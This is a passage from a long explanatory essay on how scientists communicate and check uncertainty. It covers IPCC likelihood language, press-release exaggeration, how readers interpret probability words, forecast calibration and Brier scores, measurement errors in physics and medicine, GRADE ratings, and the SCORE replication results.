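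Authors still combine the confidence and likelihood scales in ways that are hard to interpret. The IPCC told them to give a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. Yet its 2021 summary gave a very likely range for climate sensitivity of 2 °C (high confidence) to 5 °C (medium confidence). If the authors doubted the upper limit, they presumably also doubted that the range had a 90% chance of containing the true value. They could have widened the range until they had high confidence in it, or left out the likelihood term.

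The IPCC's rules are partly to blame. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors need not mention confidence when it is high or very high, which suggests that they may give a likelihood with lower confidence if they say so. Kause and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that even they gave a likelihood term a wider range of probability when it came with medium rather than high confidence. Their ranges only partly matched the official ones. Physical scientists knew the rules better than authors from other fields and followed them more often, so the working groups were probably still less consistent with one another than the IPCC had hoped. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), also cites criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

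Another objection is that the scales influence which findings get into the summaries. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, argues that research that is hard to rate, such as an anthropologist's detailed study of one community, tends not to count as a "key finding". The chapter also says that the 2007 assessment left out the rapid flow of polar ice but noted the omission. Somebody designing a sea wall would have wanted to know about the high end of the range even if scientists could not estimate its probability.

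### Governments approve the wording

Government delegates approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, and they argue about the qualifiers. *Uncertainty* recounts that at the 2021 meeting, Saudi Arabia preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" was not calibrated IPCC language. Germany's delegate asked why it was only "virtually certain", rather than a fact, that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. The IPCC authors answered that natural variability could hide the difference for a while, especially at low levels of warming.

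The German question was useful because it led the authors to explain what the remaining doubt was about. The Saudi delegation's many requests for calibrated or quantified wording also slowed the meeting. Authors expect such arguments, and some leave contentious findings in the main report, where they get less scrutiny. One author told Janzwood that having to consider confidence levels when moving a statement into the summary was a "reality check". This caution can keep weak claims out of the summary, but it may also keep out well-supported ones that a government dislikes.

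### A proposal for policy research, and the next assessment

In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2010 rules are hard to apply. They say confidence levels often come from expert judgement when they should come from a process that others could repeat. Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 rules, co-wrote the paper.

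Their proposal covers quantitative studies of what policies have achieved, such as whether a carbon tax reduced emissions. IPCC authors would base their confidence levels on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and select studies by stated methods and criteria, then appraise their quality. Where no such review exists, the proposal offers intermediate steps. Miersch and Minx, in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports*, had already complained that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research.

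Researchers now publish about as many climate studies in a year as the IPCC's first four assessments covered in total, according to the IPCC workshop paper, so no group of authors can read them all. An informal review therefore depends heavily on which studies its authors happen to know. A systematic review shows how its authors chose the studies, although somebody still has to decide how much a flaw in a study matters. The proposal would also leave findings about the physical climate, such as climate sensitivity, under the existing rules.

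The IPCC used the 2010 rules for its Fifth and Sixth Assessment Reports and appears to be using them for the Seventh. Its February 2026 workshop paper still cites them as the basis for confidence statements. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), which Working Group II submitted in March, mention a webinar for authors on uncertainty language but no revised rules. Changes are possible, because the workshop was to recommend how systematic reviews could improve the treatment of uncertainty. Any changes would reach authors in the middle of writing. In July the IPCC (2026) announced that experts would review the first draft of the Working Group I report between 10 August and 2 October.

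### From the journal to the news

Few people read IPCC summaries or medical reviews. They read the news, and journalists often work from press releases.

In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University published a study of 462 press releases about health research, which 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the journal article behind it and with the resulting news, 668 stories in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article did, and looked at three kinds of statement:

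| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans inferred from animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

If exaggerated and accurate press releases led to equally many stories, about 27 of every 100 stories based on a correlation would exaggerate causation after a release that had already done so, and about 12 would do so after an accurate release. By that estimate, roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories followed an exaggerated release. Journalists were responsible for the rest, but they don't deserve most of the blame they get.

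Scientists can exaggerate too, which this method misses because it treats the journal article as the standard. In 2012 Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues looked for "spin", meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify, in journal articles and press releases about 70 randomised trials. They found it in 40% of the abstracts' conclusions and 47% of the press releases. A release was much more likely to contain spin if the abstract did.

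Sumner's result is a correlation. Press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate the same studies in the same way, in which case a more careful release would change little. Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues tested this in a 2019 randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. In some of the releases, they tried to bring the headline and main claim into line with the evidence. News headlines based on those releases matched the evidence 56% of the time, compared with 52% for headlines based on the others.

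That difference is small, but press officers did not always accept the changes, and they also became more cautious in the comparison releases. When the researchers sorted the releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%. This larger difference is less reliable because the groups being compared were no longer randomly assigned. Press releases probably influence the news, but it is unclear from the trial how much.

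The evidence is better on whether cautious wording reduces news coverage. In the trial, 55% of the releases that researchers had assigned the more careful claims got coverage, as did 55% of the others. Sumner and colleagues' 2016 study of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories found that releases with caveats got no less coverage. The odds that a story included a caveat were more than nine times as high if the release had one. Press officers who leave out a study's limits to attract journalists seem to gain very little.

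### Summaries written by AI

Many people now get summaries of research from chatbots, which can also leave out a study's limitations. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee published a test of ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. They compared 4,900 summaries with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For example, a summary might change "patients who took the drug had lower blood pressure", which describes the people in one trial, to "the drug lowers blood pressure", which is about everyone who might take it. They also looked for summaries that turned a result into a recommendation.

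Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts. The models overgeneralised more when asked to avoid inaccuracies, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

A broader conclusion can still be correct. Researchers test drugs on a few hundred people to learn about everybody else, and after several good trials "the drug lowers blood pressure" may be the right thing to write. But a reader who sees only the broad version cannot tell whether it rests on several good trials or one small one. The percentages are also a poor guide to current chatbots, because the test covered models released up to early 2025, which companies have since replaced.

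For its special report on cities, the IPCC has told authors not to use AI to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions. The workshop paper, which the IPCC has not endorsed, goes further and says that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings at all. One reason it gives is that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident. That is a good reason to distrust ratings from such models, but it does not show that every future model will be overconfident.

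### What readers take the words to mean

People supply their own probabilities when a writer expresses uncertainty only in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

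News readers can also miss distinctions that scientists consider important. In four experiments that Adams and colleagues published in 2017, people judged how strongly different headlines implied a cause. They rated "makes" and "increases" as the most causal, but did not consistently distinguish "linked to" from "might cause". When a journalist chooses "linked to" because a study found only a correlation, many readers will take it as a weak claim about a cause.

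In a 2009 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 assessment and asked what probabilities the authors had meant by the likelihood terms. Some participants saw only the words, some could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and some saw a numerical range printed beside each term. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but printing the numbers brought their answers closer to the official ranges.

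Budescu and colleagues published a much larger version in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages. Participants either had access to the table or saw the numbers beside the words. In every sample, readers thought "very likely" outcomes were less probable than the IPCC meant and "very unlikely" outcomes more probable. Numbers beside the words reduced the error and made readers of different languages agree more closely.

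Such a misreading can be large enough to matter. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the finding is wrong, when the authors put that chance at 10% at most. The same habit makes remote dangers seem more probable, since a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% has at least tripled the stated probability.

The way researchers measure this pattern may partly explain it. "Very likely" covers 90% to 100%, so a careless answer can fall far below the range but cannot fall above it. Random mistakes will therefore pull the average towards 50% even if most people understand the term. They are probably not the whole explanation, because in the 2009 study the answers also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change, as they would if people read their own opinions into a vague word.

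Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people gave the same verbal term a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. Mastrandrea and colleagues mention evidence of this effect but do not suggest different words for severe outcomes.

Readers are much more likely to understand a probability term as intended when its numerical range appears beside it. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 924 people and the scale that American intelligence agencies use. Only 32% of answers matched the official meaning when readers saw no definitions, compared with 66% when the range stood in brackets beside the term. Putting the definitions in a table that readers could click on, or in a box that appeared when they hovered over the term, did not help substantially.

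Readers may also apply a definition they learned elsewhere. US intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean 55–80% and "very likely" to mean 80–95%, while the IPCC uses the same terms to mean 66–100% and 90–100%. An intelligence analyst who applies the agencies' definition to a climate report will misread "likely" unless the report gives the number.

The InterAcademy Council recommended in 2010 that the IPCC give probabilities in numbers as well as words. The IPCC replied that it would highlight the definitions more often and encourage authors to report exact figures when they could. Its 2021 summary still defines the terms in a footnote, much like the separate table that helped readers so little in the experiments. Writing "very likely (90–100%)" every time would make dense sentences denser, but it would probably prevent more misunderstandings than the footnote does. This would not help with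 confidence levels, which no longer have numerical definitions.

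## Whether measurements and forecasts err as often as their authors say

Even if every reader knew that "very likely" means at least 90%, the number would be useful only if such findings turned out to be right at least 90% of the time. Checking this requires many findings, just as checking a rain forecaster's accuracy requires many forecasts.

The tester groups the claims by stated probability, waits for the outcomes, and counts how many in each group came true. A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and the proportion that came true on the vertical axis. The points for a well-calibrated forecaster lie close to the diagonal. If only 70% of the claims a forecaster rates 90% likely come true, and 30% of those he rates 10% likely do, his points form a line flatter than the diagonal. He is overconfident at both ends.

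Checking calibration requires fairly large groups of claims. Someone who makes ten claims at 90% confidence and is perfectly calibrated will still get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, through bad luck. With 100 such claims, she will practically never get 70 or fewer right.

### Scoring a forecaster

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for probability forecasts in 1950. A rain forecast's score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 on a wet day and 0.64 on a dry one. The Brier score is the average over all the forecasts, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

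In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts:

*Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty*

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often the events in that group happened. Despite the name, a low value is good, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets 0. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's event frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by 1 minus that frequency, so it depends on the weather, not the forecaster.

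Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Anna forecasts an 80% chance of rain for 50 of the days and 20% for the other 50. It rains on 40 days in the first group and 10 in the second. Ben divides the days the same way but forecasts 100% and 0%. Carla forecasts 50% every day.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (80% or 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
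| Ben (100% or 0%) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Carla (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Carla always states the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Ben is overconfident but scores better than Carla because he can tell wetter days from drier ones. His fault is also easier to correct, because once he learns that it rains on only 80% of his "certain" days, he can say 80% instead and match Anna. Carla would have to learn enough meteorology to tell the days apart.

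Brier scores can be compared only when the forecasts are for the same events. In a desert where it rains on 10% of days, Carla could forecast a 10% chance of rain every day and score 0.09, which is lower, and so better, than Anna's 0.16 in a climate where rain is harder to predict. Fischhoff makes a similar point in Issues in Science and Technology about Oregon's Willamette Valley, where a forecaster could often be right just by predicting rain all winter and none all summer.

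### Measurements of physical constants

Measurements are harder to score than rain forecasts because nobody knows the true value. But a later, more precise measurement can stand in for it.

Robert Millikan made a well-known error when he measured the charge of the electron in 1912 by watching charged drops of oil. His result turned out 15 years later to be 0.6% off, three times his stated standard error, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, a reprint of a 1986 study). *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, the same paper, also describes six measurements of a quantity in particle physics that agreed reasonably well before 1973. Later, more accurate measurements consistently differed from the average of those six by about seven standard errors, and nobody had found out what went wrong in the experiments.

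To see how common such errors were, Henrion and Fischhoff calculated a "surprise index", the share of new results that lie more than 2.3 standard errors from the old one. If errors follow a bell curve of the stated width, this should be about 2%. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, put the index for physical measurements at about 10 to 40%. But 2% is right only if the new result has no error. If the new measurement is twice as precise as the old one, about 4% of results should be surprises even when everyone has stated their errors correctly, which is still far below the observed range.

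The statistician W. J. Youden had described a likely cause much earlier, in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961). He noted that laboratories often estimated their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how closely a laboratory's own results agree, but it would not reveal a systematic error like Millikan's.

Measurements can also agree more closely than their stated errors would predict. The ratio between two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, should be exactly one if all the calibrations are correct. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff found that measurements of this ratio clustered very closely around one. Given the stated errors, the chance of such close agreement was only 1 in 200. The experimenters knew what answer to expect, and some may have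 stopped looking for mistakes when they got it.

### Bailey's 41,000 measurements

The largest study of this kind is *Not Normal*, by the Toronto physicist David Bailey (2018). He collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, each measured independently at least five times. The measurements came from medical trials, nuclear physics, particle physics, and exercises in which many laboratories measure the same thing, such as the mercury in a sample of salmon. He did not correct old results using later knowledge, because he wanted to know how accurate the stated errors were at the time.

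Bailey compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity. For each pair, he divided the difference by the combined standard error:

*z = |difference between the results| / √(first standard error² + second standard error²)*

The invented laboratories that measured 2.0 and 7.0 have a z of about 4.5. This method allows for error in both results, so it avoids the difficulty with the surprise index. If the errors follow bell curves of the stated width, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and exceed 5 in about one pair in 1.75 million. The real figures were very different:

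| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 | z above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

Disagreements of more than five standard errors were about 35,000 times as common as expected in medicine and about 200,000 times as common in the comparisons between laboratories. To cover 95% of the disagreements, a range would have to extend 3.5 standard errors each way in medicine and 9 in the comparisons between laboratories, instead of the usual 1.96.

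Bailey's data have heavy tails, meaning that very large disagreements are much more common than on a bell curve. On a bell curve, a z above 10 is nearly 40 quadrillion times rarer than a z above 5. In the nuclear data, it was only about four times rarer. Student-t distributions fitted best. They resemble a bell curve in the middle but fall off much more slowly at the edges.

Bailey found that researchers judge the typical size of their errors fairly well, and physicists may even overstate it a little. Their stated errors are unreliable mainly because a few mistakes are very large. Understating every error by the same factor would not produce the observed pattern. If the true errors were all twice the stated ones, z would exceed 5 in about 1.2% of pairs, not far from the medical figure, but it would exceed 10 less than once in a million pairs.

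He gives several examples. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard errors from the accepted one. Its researchers took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but wrong assumption about part of their apparatus. At the American standards institute, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several measurements of radioactive half-lives. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of some water as 139,352 units, with a stated error of 0.82, when the true value was about 31.

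Bailey's explanation is that scientists look for systematic errors by changing the conditions and seeing whether the answer changes. Large errors are easier to catch this way, but the checks usually share some people, equipment and theory, so few are truly independent, and occasionally a large error gets past them all. Publication bias is not the main cause, since the heaviest tails were in comparisons between laboratories, where nobody knows the expected answer or the other laboratories' results. Dropping results from before 2000 did not shrink the tails much.

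The medical figures may overstate error, because two trials can disagree without either being wrong. The largest medical inconsistency was over how often children got a fever after two types of whooping cough vaccine, and the trials had studied different populations and defined minor side effects differently. On the other hand, the method misses any error that all the measurements share. Physics results published close together agreed better than results published years apart, which suggests that physicists working around the same time shared expectations or methods. So the true error rates in physics could be higher than those in the table.

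Particle physicists have adapted to this by generally announcing a discovery only when a result is at least five standard errors from what they would expect without a new effect. If errors followed a bell curve, this rule would allow about one false alarm in millions. But in Bailey's particle data, about 1 pair of measurements in 40 disagreed by that much, so the rule probably gives something closer to the 5% error rate that other scientists say they accept. Careful cooperation can make such large errors rarer. When six leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as mass and length, Bailey estimated that about 0.1% of results would be five standard errors out, which is still about a thousand times the rate for a bell curve.

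### Weather forecasters and other experts

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated experts. Murphy and the decision theorist Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that it rained on about 70% of the days when American forecasters had given a 70% chance of rain. Hammitt and Shlyakhter credit this to practice, since forecasters make many similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right.

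People without that practice usually do much worse. When experts and lay people give ranges that they think have a 98% chance of containing a number that can be looked up, 20 to 45% of the true values typically fall outside. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from foreign policy experts for many years and found that they were generally overconfident, and that events they were sure of often did not happen.

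However, feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also cite a study in which doctors estimated patients' chances of survival reasonably well, although doctors do not routinely put numbers on such chances. Financial analysts soon learn what companies earned, yet they still greatly overestimated earnings growth. Analysts may have reasons to please the companies they cover, while weather forecasters gain little from predicting good weather.

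Forecasters can also remain overconfident when they have better information. The US Department of Energy published low, middle and high forecasts of what the country's energy use would be in 1990, and Shlyakhter and colleagues later checked nearly 400 of them. The forecasts made in 1987 were generally closer to the truth than those made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the true values fell outside them just as badly. The department had not said how likely its ranges were to contain the true values, so Shlyakhter and colleagues assumed 68%. On that assumption, almost half the outcomes were more than two standard errors from the forecast, when about 5% should have been.

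### Climate projections

Climate scientists wait decades for feedback on their projections, but the early ones are now old enough to check. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed, and found that ten were consistent with it.

A climate model calculates how much the Earth will warm if greenhouse gases and other influences change by a given amount. Forecasters also have to guess that amount, which depends on economics and politics. James Hansen's main projection from 1988 was too warm largely because it assumed too much methane and too many chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that the Montreal Protocol later restricted. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating. On that test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with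 the observations.

Adjusting the forecasts after the event is fair as a test of the physics, because the models were not meant to predict treaties. But such adjustments can also be used to excuse failure, and a planner in 1988 who wanted to know how warm the world would get would have cared about the unadjusted result. The comparison also does not measure calibration, since most early projections had no stated probability and a vague projection is easily "consistent" with what happens. The 17 projections are not independent tests either, because they cover overlapping years and use much of the same physics.

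Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues published a similar check on sea level in 2025. In the mid-1990s the IPCC's middle projection was a rise of almost 8 cm over the next 30 years, and the sea rose about 9 cm. The IPCC had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated something else for the total to come so close. Because these errors partly cancelled, the close match offers little reassurance about projections for later decades, when the ice sheets could contribute much more.

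### COVID-19 deaths

In April 2020 Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, four questions about how the pandemic would affect people by the end of the year. For each answer, the experts gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. On average, an expert's ranges contained the truth for 1.8 of the four questions, or 45%. The median expert expected about 30,000 deaths in the United Kingdom, but there were about 75,000.

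The researchers put the same questions to 2,086 members of the public, whose ranges contained the truth only about 12% of the time, considerably less often than the experts' ranges. The experts knew more than the public but still overestimated how much they knew.

This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than 560 independent answers would be. All four questions concerned the same pandemic, so anyone who failed to foresee the autumn wave was likely to get several wrong. A group of well-calibrated experts would sometimes do this badly on a single pandemic. Measuring their calibration properly would require their forecasts for many outbreaks.

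Forecasts over shorter periods are easier to score. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated weekly forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from 27 models and a forecast that combined many of them. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual models. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts made 20 weeks ahead as for those made one week ahead.

### Whether "high certainty" medical evidence lasts

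GRADE assigns no official probabilities to its certainty ratings. In a survey, however, 208 people who produce or use systematic reviews expected at least 86% of findings with the top rating to remain stable as new studies came in. Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested this expectation in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades*, using a version of GRADE that an American government health agency had slightly adapted.

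Gartlehner and colleagues began with 50 bodies of evidence that Cochrane reviewers had rated high quality, each containing more than eight randomised trials. For each one, they took the first few trials, then added the next few, and so on, producing 160 partial sets in total. Two reviewers who did not know the eventual result rated each set. The true effect of a treatment is almost never known, so the researchers used the estimate from the full body of evidence in its place. They called an early estimate stable if it was similar in size to the final one and its statistical significance had not changed.

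Only 71 to 76% of the early estimates with a high rating were stable, depending on the exact definition. By the strictest definition, 54% of those with the lowest rating were also stable, although users expected no more than 33%. Gartlehner and colleagues found that a stable estimate had a better rating than an unstable one 56 to 58% of the time, counting ties as half. Random ratings would give 50%. In Murphy's terms, the ratings had very little resolution. Two members of the team belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

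There are two reasons to doubt that GRADE is quite this poor. First, only 17 of the 160 sets had a high rating, and if the true rate of stability were 86%, 12 or fewer of 17 estimates would be stable by chance about 8% of the time. Second, and probably more important, every set came from a question on which the evidence eventually became strong. The sample left out questions on which early trials were misleading and the evidence stayed confused, so its early, low-rated estimates were probably more stable than most.

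A later study, *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024), avoided this problem by examining 150 Cochrane reviews that had since been updated with new data, whatever their rating. Of the 29 findings rated high, 27 (93%) kept the same direction and level of statistical significance. The figures were 76% for moderate, 65% for low and 75% for very low. Findings rated high were therefore more likely to hold up, but the three lower ratings hardly differed from one another.

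This test was also easier to pass. In a typical update of a high-rated finding, the standard error fell by 13%, which means the old data still supplied about three quarters of the information in the new estimate, so the estimate could hardly move far. Patients can reasonably rely on a high rating, but should not assume that "moderate" evidence will last longer than "very low" evidence.

### Which claims to count together

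Each of these tests depends on which claims someone decides to group together. Suppose a physicist has measured the mass of a stable particle and wants to know how often such results disagree with others by more than five standard errors. The rate is 2.4% across all of Bailey's particle data, but 0.7% for stable particles, which are often easier to study. Her measurement belongs to both groups. She could narrow the group further, to her own laboratory and then to her own technique, until only her measurement was left and she could no longer calculate a rate.

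Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't always settle which class to use. The six national laboratories did very well with physical standards, but their errors had much heavier tails when they analysed chemicals. If one of them measures a new kind of thing, it is hard to say which record applies.

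The difficulty is greater for a whole theory, which is a single case and has no error rate of its own. General relativity belongs to the class of fundamental theories of gravity, and its best-known predecessor, Newton's, turned out not to be exactly true. It also belongs to the class of theories that have passed a century of precise tests, which has a much better record, at least for approximate truth. The pessimistic argument that today's theories are probably false relies on the broad class of all past theories. A defender of a particular theory will prefer a narrower class, and counting outcomes cannot show which class is the right one to use.

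If someone gives general relativity a 99% chance of being approximately true, nobody can score that judgement by itself. People can score the theory's numerical predictions and check how that person's other 99% claims turned out. But a good record carries over only to similar claims, so a meteorologist who is well calibrated about tomorrow's rain has not shown that she is well calibrated about climate sensitivity.

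Nobody will be able to score the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity soon either, because the full warming takes centuries to appear. Of the 17 temperature projections, 14 passed the second test, which is some reason to trust the range. These projections are a closer comparison than the energy forecasts because they rely on much of the same physics. But the energy forecasts, with their narrow ranges, are still a reason to suspect that the IPCC's range is too narrow, since experts in many fields have made that mistake.

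## How often published findings hold up when tested again

Unlike weather forecasts, most scientific papers don't include the probability that their conclusion is true. Many instead report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. As the blood pressure drug example showed, a significant result does not mean the conclusion has a 95% chance of being true.

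Without stated probabilities, nobody can measure the calibration of published papers directly. The nearest thing is to test their findings again and count how many hold up. Researchers can do this in three ways:

- They can reproduce a finding, by running the same analysis on the same data.
- They can reanalyse it, by applying a different but reasonable analysis to the same data.
- They can replicate it, by testing the same claim with new data.

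The largest project to do all three is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which published its main results in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who proposed it, wanted a kind of credit score for science, so that officials could tell which findings were safe to base a policy on. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. They drew claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals.

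### The same data and the same analysis

The main obstacle to reproducing a finding, which means having someone else repeat the same analysis on the same data, is getting the data. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and could get them from the original researchers for only 144. For 38 more, they could rebuild the dataset from its original sources, such as a census.

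A research team tried to reproduce the published results of 143 papers. It got exactly the same numbers for 54% of them and at least roughly the same numbers for 74%, meaning effects within 15% of the original and p-values within 0.05. When both data and code had been shared, these figures were 77% and 91%. When the team had to rebuild the dataset, the figures were 11% and 38%.

Many of the failures are therefore probably due to incomplete descriptions of what the original researchers did, and the published numbers may be right. Incomplete descriptions do not explain the 9% of papers that failed even with the data and code. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) got a similar result, reproducing over 85% of the claims in 110 articles from leading journals in two fields that share data more often than most.

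### The same data and different analysts

Researchers have to make many choices when they analyse data, such as which people to leave out, how to define a variable like "income", and which statistical model to use. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) gave the data from each of 100 studies to at least five analysts and asked them to test one claim from that study as they thought best.

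Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. More than half of the analysts agreed with the original in 80 of the 100 studies, and all of them agreed in 34. That is more than the roughly 22 studies we would expect if each had five reanalyses, each with an independent 74% chance of agreeing.

The analysts agreed less about the size of the effects. Only 34% of their estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20. The New York Times wrongly reported the 57% as the share of studies in which all the teams got roughly the original result. The correct figure was 23%.

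Experiments held up better than observational studies. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 47% of the experiments but only 27% of the observational studies, which usually require more choices about how to analyze the data. Analysts who rated themselves as experts disagreed with the original conclusion about as often as the others. Some analysts may have made mistakes, or looked for a different answer because a new result is more interesting. Others may have stayed close to the published analysis, which they were allowed to see.

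Brodeur and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In their reanalyses, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published size. But even if most conclusions hold up, the uncertainty intervals in many papers are too narrow, because they don't account for how much results would vary among competent analysts.

### New data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The original papers had reported a positive result for every claim. Other researchers reviewed the replication plans in advance, and the teams used the original materials when they could. They collected new data for 98 of the papers and found existing data that the original study had not used for the other 66. The median sample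 was 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. If the original effects were as large as reported, a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting them.

The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result in the same direction as the original. By this criterion, 55% of the claims replicated. Some papers contributed many claims, so Tyner and colleagues also weighted the results to count each paper once, which gave 49% (95% interval 44 to 55%). Another 40% of papers showed no significant effect when replicated, and 10% showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

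The effects were also much smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63% in education, but those figures come from only 24 and 13 papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier projects had similar results. In the early 2010s, the psychologist Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science and helped lead SCORE, repeated 100 psychology studies with colleagues, and 39% of the repeats matched the original result. In a later project with cancer biologists, fewer than half of 50 experiments held up.

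SCORE's 49% applies to prominent journals in the social and behavioural sciences, not to science in general, and the most recent papers are from 2018. Many journals have since begun to require authors to share data and code. The teams also chose replications partly by what they could afford, completing them for 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers, and nobody knows whether cheap studies replicate better or worse than expensive ones.

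### Thirteen ways to count a success

The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen criteria and got rates from 29% to 75%, with a median of 49%. Five of them show why the range is so wide:

| Criterion for success | Papers that met it |
|---|---|
| The effect is significant when original and replication data are pooled | 75% |
| The replication falls in the range predicted from the original, allowing for chance in both studies | 51% |
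| The replication is significant and in the same direction | 49% |
| The replication's estimate falls inside the original's uncertainty interval | 39% |
| The original estimate falls inside the replication's uncertainty interval | 29% |

The 75% figure overstates replication because it counts the original result as part of the evidence, and the project had picked that result for being positive.

The 29% figure is too harsh. A larger study has a narrower interval, so an accurate original estimate can easily fall outside it. With samples of 206 and 545, this would happen about 30% of the time even if both studies were flawless and measured the same effect. The replications did poorly both on the significance criterion, which matters most for knowing whether an effect exists, and on agreement between the two estimates, which matters for knowing its size.

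### Why effects shrink

Published effects can shrink when tested again, even if every researcher is honest and every effect is real. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points, and many small trials measure its effect, each with a standard error of 2 points. A trial gets a significant result only if its estimate is at least 3.9 points, or 1.96 standard errors. About 17% of the trials will reach that threshold by luck. If journals publish only those, the average published estimate will be about 5 points. A large replication will find an effect of about 2 points, which is 60% smaller than the published average.

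This example combines low power, since each trial has only a 17% chance of detecting the effect, with selective publication. The later fall from 5 to 2 is regression to the mean, in which results selected for being extreme are usually less extreme when repeated. The fall in SCORE from 0.25 to 0.10 is also 60%, although its papers surely included some real effects, some false ones, and some that the original researchers had inflated by trying several analyses and reporting the best one.

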